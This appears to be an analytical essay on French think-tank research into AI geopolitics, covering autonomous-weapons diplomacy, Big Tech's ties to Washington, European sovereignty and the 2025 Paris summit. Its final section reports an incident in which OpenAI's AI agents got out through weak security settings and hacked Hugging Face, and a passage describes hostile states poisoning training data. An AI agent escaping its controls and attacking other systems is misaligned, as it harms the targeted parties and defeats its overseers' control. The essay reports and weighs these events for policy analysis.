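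Santopinto expects tougher international competition to weaken restraint, and thinks the Commission could change its position on funding, as the European Parliament appears to have done on principle. Filipowicz hopes instead that careful regulation will become one of Europe's strengths. Member states kept defence out of the AI Act, which so far supports Santopinto's view of how governments will behave but doesn't prove that restraint would make France weaker.

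The difficulty is greater for a treaty. In the July 2026 debate Vincent Ledoux, a deputy from President Macron's party, counted about twenty states, including Mexico and Austria, that want an immediate ban. The United States considers existing law sufficient. France, Germany, Britain and Japan hold positions between these two, while Russia and China sometimes obstruct and sometimes abstain. Ledoux feared that an ambitious treaty would bind only the countries that already agreed with it and put them at a disadvantage. Pribetich's main reply, that parliament could express a wish without constraining French diplomats, did not address this concern.

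As a partial answer, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes binding rules against the most unacceptable autonomous weapons rather than a ban on all of them. It argues that clear rules would also spare designers costly changes later. A narrow ban would put its members at less of a disadvantage if rivals stayed out, but it would also leave more weapons legal, including many of those that worry Santopinto.

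France has responded to the problem by staying with the Geneva convention. In 2024 the foreign ministry argued that the convention was the only forum where states could adopt measures that the likely makers of such weapons would accept and apply. The November conference showed the weakness of this argument, because those makers can also veto the measures. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Brazil, had proposed opening negotiations. France was not among them, even though it supports a binding protocol, and the Assemblée nationale's European affairs committee had adopted a resolution in June asking the government to promote such talks.

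Santopinto wrote in 2024 that an international rule on something so poorly defined was almost impossible. He was right that no rule would be agreed, but a better definition would probably not have changed that. According to Løvold, the Russian delegation said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. If France joined them, it would have a better chance of securing binding rules, but it would also face the imbalance that Ledoux described.

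## Technology companies, US-China rivalry and the governance of AI

IRIS created its observatory on the geopolitics of digital and emerging technologies in February 2025, the month Paris hosted an international AI summit. In the leaflet announcing it, IRIS (2025) promises work on the economic as well as the geopolitical effects of new technologies.

Boulenguer, who directs the observatory, is a staff economist at IRIS and studies how new technologies change tax evasion, money laundering and corruption. The institute's other main authors on AI are outside associates from universities, according to the profiles in its *Équipe de recherche* (2026). Thibout teaches political science at Sciences Po Strasbourg and wrote his doctoral thesis on Google in France. Ophélie Coelho is a doctoral student who used to work in IT. Philippe Barbet is an emeritus professor of economics who specialises in telecommunications,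 the internet and AI.

IRIS's *Observatoire géopolitique du numérique et des technologies émergentes* has taken an interest in whether companies are spending too much on AI. It lists a November 2025 analysis called "AI Bubble and Military Bottleneck". Barbet (2026) discusses the risks of the race to build giant data centres in *Le projet Stargate*.

### Thibout on Google and the state

Thibout told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that private innovation in AI rests on public foundations, especially military ones. He was speaking at a round table on the international stakes of AI, held on 15 May 2024 according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2024). IRIS lists it under 2025, apparently by mistake, so the institute's count of eight parliamentary hearings for that year is probably too high. Thibout's university CV (2022) lists three earlier hearings, on digital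 sovereignty, European regulation and China.

Thibout's history of AI begins in the 1940s with Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who worked on predicting an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. From the 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency spent millions of dollars a year on AI laboratories at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. Thibout argues that the state funds such research because the returns are too uncertain for private investors. In his view, only a state can spend so much on it or offer companies long contracts that shelter them from the market. He even calls the United States a planned economy.

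Google is Thibout's main example. Larry Page and Sergey Brin designed its search engine as doctoral students at Stanford. According to Thibout, their research was funded partly by the National Science Foundation, NASA, the defence department and the National Security Agency, and partly by companies such as IBM. Venture capital came later. This is good evidence that the state helped pay for the research from which Google grew, but weaker evidence of planning, since public agencies also fund much research that never leads to a company like Google.

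Thibout also thinks such companies remain tied to their government. In 2018 Google, under pressure from its employees, announced that it would leave a large contract to supply image recognition for military drones. That same month it signed an AI partnership with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is prominent in China's policy of joining civilian and military research. By Thibout's account, the US defence secretary and top general told a Senate committee that Google was close to treason. Public opinion turned against the big technology companies, politicians followed, and the companies began to withdraw from China, partly because China was also pushing them out. Thibout concludes that they may occasionally defy Washington but will obey it in the long run.

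Governments also depend on technology companies. Political scientists say a company has *instrumental* power when it acts to influence a government, for example by lobbying, and *structural* power when the government takes its interests into account without being asked, because it needs the company's investment, jobs or technology.

Google has both instrumental and structural power in Europe. Futura-Mobility's *Artificial Intelligence*, a French transport think tank's account of a conference, counts 890 technology lobbyists in Brussels in 2025, more than there are members of the European Parliament. Benoît Tabaka of Google France gave evidence of the company's structural power when he spoke to the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee in February 2025 (*Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Google had about 2,000 employees in France and 300 researchers at its AI centre there. Some of its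 former researchers had helped to found French AI companies, and it had worked with the state employment service to help 22,000 jobseekers use AI. A minister considering tough measures against Google would have to take these contributions into account.

Thibout argues that French and European leaders have accepted this position. They doubt that they can build another Google, so they try to attract the existing one and hope never to fall out with it or with Washington. The committee's chairman, Jean-Louis Bourlanges, found this worrying. In his summary, the companies bring the technology and France brings Versailles, and Thibout replied that France also brings talent.

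Asma Mhalla, a researcher from outside IRIS who spoke at the same session, was less worried about the companies obeying Washington. She said Google had announced a cloud service that a customer could cut off completely from the United States in a crisis. Thibout doubted the companies could separate themselves from their government in that way.

Events have since given him some support. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced Claude models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The French deputy Xavier Albertini raised the case in a question to the government, the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, because people across Europe had lost access overnight to tools they used. Anthropic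 complied despite its strong commercial interest in keeping those customers. The case doesn't settle the argument about the cloud, since a disconnected service already running in France would be harder to switch off than a model running on American servers.

Thibout's economic argument has held up less well. He told deputies in 2024 that only states could make such large investments with such uncertain returns. Eight months later, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in AI over four years. Public money explains much of how AI began, but private investors now fund a large part of its expansion.

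### Coelho on private infrastructure

Coelho starts from internet infrastructure, such as undersea cables, data centres and cloud services (rented computing power and storage). She wrote *Géopolitique du numérique* (2023), with a subtitle about imperialism advancing "à pas de géants" (with giant strides), and IRIS lists "private imperialism" among her subjects.

IRIS describes her doctoral thesis as a study of how digitisation changes the balance of power in southern Africa, and what happens to a state's sovereignty when private companies control infrastructure it cannot do without. She uses the idea of nodal power, which generally means the advantage of holding a point that other people's traffic must pass through, such as the place where a cable comes ashore. She also studies chains of dependence. A tax office, for instance, might buy software that runs on a rented cloud service in a foreign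 company's data centre, connected by a cable the company partly owns. The office could replace the software fairly easily, but replacing the cloud service, data centre and cable would be much harder, and the company knows this when it sets its prices.

Thibout and Coelho agree that these companies exercise political power and that markets alone do not explain their rise. But Thibout sees an American company as tied to the American state, while Coelho uses "private imperialism" to describe the company as an imperial power itself. Thibout draws on the history of public funding, disputes between companies and the US government, and his research on Google in France. Coelho studies countries with far less bargaining power than France, where one might expect companies to face the fewest constraints.

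Both could easily be right, because a company can dominate a small state and still obey a large one. Southern Africa is a good place to study domination, but studying it can't show what Google would do if Washington objected. The "private" part of Coelho's phrase also fits poorly with what Mhalla told deputies, which was that China is building much of Africa's digital infrastructure and exporting an authoritarian model along with the equipment.

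IRIS's journal has also covered the physical side of digital power. Julia Tasse, who runs the institute's ocean programme, directed or co-directed a 2025 dossier on the geopolitics of maritime data, *L'océan transparent ?*. Such data include ships' positions and seabed maps, which are useful to navies and cable-laying companies. She also directed or co-directed a 2026 dossier on resilience, *Guerre des systèmes*.

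### Who leads in AI

On 2 April 2026 IRIS and NEOMA Business School held a conference in Paris on the economics and geopolitics of AI. Boulenguer chaired a round table with Thibout, Barbet and Marie Garin, a postdoctoral researcher at the CNRS, the French national research centre.

According to Futura-Mobility, Thibout stressed China's strengths, saying that it dominates rare earths, leads the world in AI patent filings and has an industrial policy that enlists giants such as Alibaba. He had told deputies in 2024 that the Chinese government wanted its 2017 AI plan to raise productivity through machines, which matters in a country with a low birth rate, and to improve the tools for surveillance and social control that the government was already using against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

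Barbet stressed that American companies dominate every stage of AI, from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's cloud to the models. He called the market "extremely locked in" and attributed this to path dependence, in which an early lead shapes later choices and so tends to last.

As of late 2026, Barbet's ranking looks like the better guide to who has the best models. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. China can lead in patent filings and still be second in models, because filings count applications regardless of quality. Free models can still win users in poorer countries. Thibout sees DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in this way and described it as a weapon in the contest.

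The market may be less closed to newcomers than Barbet thinks. Anthropic, one of the leaders he names, was founded only in 2021, and DeepSeek surprised investors in early 2025 with a model that apparently cost much less than its American rivals. But both examples concern models, and newcomers have had far less success against Nvidia or the big cloud companies.

Thibout recalled that in the 1980s the United States feared Japan's lead in computing and started a billion-dollar AI programme in response. Japan's financial crisis then ended the contest, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of the current race.

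### Europe's choices

Barbet said at the conference that "referees don't win matches." He thinks Europe has to become a credible industrial player as well as a regulator, probably with a different model from the American one. He admits that Europe will struggle to close the gap.

Two deputies, Alain David and Laetitia Saint-Paul, made the same case against relying on regulation in their parliamentary report on AI in foreign interference. Thibout gave evidence to their inquiry, but IRIS's annual report gives only the subject of the hearing. The committee examined the deputies' report on 3 December 2025, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2025) covers the debate. The deputies complained that France tries to detect hostile campaigns on foreign platforms with tools it doesn't control. They said Europe puts less energy into making its own technology than into commenting on and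 regulating other people's.

The debate also covered the poisoning of training data. A hostile state can publish large amounts of false text so that AI models learn and repeat it, after which readers can no longer see where it came from. A European rule against this would be hard to enforce on foreign authors, but a European model-maker could at least check its own training data.

Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from La France insoumise, objected that the report described Russian interference in detail but barely covered the American companies. He cited Elon Musk's use of his network X to support the German party AfD. Saint-Paul answered that the report did cover American control over how AI is produced and distributed. Thibout's view of the companies strengthens Le Gall's objection, because if the companies cannot separate themselves from Washington, their conduct in a European election is partly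 a diplomatic matter.

Thibout defends regulation on democratic grounds that have little to do with competition. He told deputies in 2024 that a democracy should limit surveillance whatever it hopes to gain in growth and jobs, and that Europe couldn't export its model while ignoring its own values. He was less impressed than many by the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its exceptions let the authorities identify people remotely in real time, for example by their faces, and he found them specific but broad enough to invite abuse. He wanted parliament to restrain the French state before turning to companies, and said that the national data-protection authority had had almost no power over the state since 2004.

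This is a good but limited answer to Barbet's referee. France can stop its own police from scanning faces without having an AI industry. Enforcing rules on foreign models is harder, because it means confronting companies that Europe needs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some provisions of the AI Act, a delay that Saint-Paul said she could not understand.

Thibout said that the United States and China had both built their industries with massive state intervention, while Europe mostly waits for the market to produce a good result. He himself raised the obvious counterexample of Quaero, a search engine that President Jacques Chirac launched in 2006 to compete with Google. It began as a European project, shrank to a Franco-German one and failed badly. He said it failed because nobody can innovate from nothing, whereas Google's search engine came out of decades of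 research and of ties between Stanford and the defence department. But this makes his advice on public investment hard to test, since a government could spend for twenty years before learning whether it had chosen well.

Garin also questioned investment in data centres, saying that existing ones were underused. She compared the building boom to that of American railways between 1880 and 1893, when owners often earned more from construction and land than from running trains. Her comparison is a warning more to investors than to governments, because a railway's tracks remain after it goes bankrupt, although chips lose their value much faster than rails.

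When people in France talk about home-grown suppliers, they usually mean Mistral AI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave evidence in May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Mhalla had used Mistral to show how hard independence is, since it had foreign shareholders and relied on American cloud companies. Tabaka replied, in effect, that Mistral's models could also run in French data centres. Mistral has been raising money for its own giant data centre near Paris, which critics oppose because of the electricity and water it would use.

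Thibout called European digital sovereignty "presque une fausse question" (almost a false question), because governments were not really pursuing it in 2024. The loss of Anthropic's models two years later gave them a better reason to do so. A French model would be worth having even if it did not match the best American one, as long as it could keep an office running for the weeks when the American one is unavailable.

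### The Paris summit

France held its AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. A few days earlier Anne Bouverot, who organised it for President Macron, told the foreign affairs committee that she expected the final declaration to reflect a consensus on "inclusive" AI. She also announced a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition on sustainable AI, and said openly that France wanted to put itself and Europe on the economic map. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the declaration.

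Thibout had noticed a problem with the economic aim nine months earlier, at the 2024 round table. Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's party, welcomed the investments that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced in France, and looked forward to the summit. She then asked how France could protect itself from interference through foreign investment, and Thibout pointed out that she seemed to be contradicting herself.

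Thibout's account of companies and states would explain the American refusal fairly well, because Washington had little reason to accept even a non-binding text that might encourage limits on its companies. Britain's refusal is harder to explain. The British government said the declaration was too vague on global governance and national security. It was also courting American technology companies, as he says European governments generally do, but that doesn't prove the official reason false.

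The EU announced a €200 billion AI investment plan at the summit, which Futura-Mobility misdates to February 2026. Barbet's remark about referees was a comment on this change of direction. Le Gall was harsher about the summit in the December 2025 debate, saying that Macron had rolled out the red carpet for the American companies even as Vice-President Vance attacked European regulation on their behalf. Thibout similarly described leaders who court investors and hope to avoid a quarrel, but allowed that they may be right to think Europe will never build its own Google.

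### AI safety and loss of control

These researchers say little about loss of control over AI. The dangers Thibout described to deputies come mostly from what people do with AI. Employers could replace workers who would then be too poor to buy anything, governments could watch everyone, and citizens could lose trust in a state that deals with them through machines nobody can explain. He even said that governments find machines attractive partly because machines do not strike, refuse orders or rebel, "sauf innovations radicales" (barring radical innovations).

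That exception matters more now than it did in 2024. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Three months earlier, a guest speaker at the IRIS-NEOMA conference, the entrepreneur Gilles Babinet, had brought up loss of control. He said the prospect of an AI able to improve itself and surpass humans was driving the race, though he called it a gamble. In the remarks Futura-Mobility reports, Thibout and Barbet kept to industrial policy and market power.

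In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, an Ifri briefing from October, Pajot (2026) doubts the predictions of catastrophe that followed the Hugging Face incident. He blames the incident mainly on OpenAI's inadequate security settings and thinks the company shifted responsibility onto its agents. He also distrusts the big AI companies' sudden agreement that a pause and regulation are needed, because they could use new rules to protect their hold on the market.

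Thibout would probably recognise that suspicion, since he studies companies' influence over the state. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Bad settings explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company's systems once they could, which is what worries people who fear losing control of AI.
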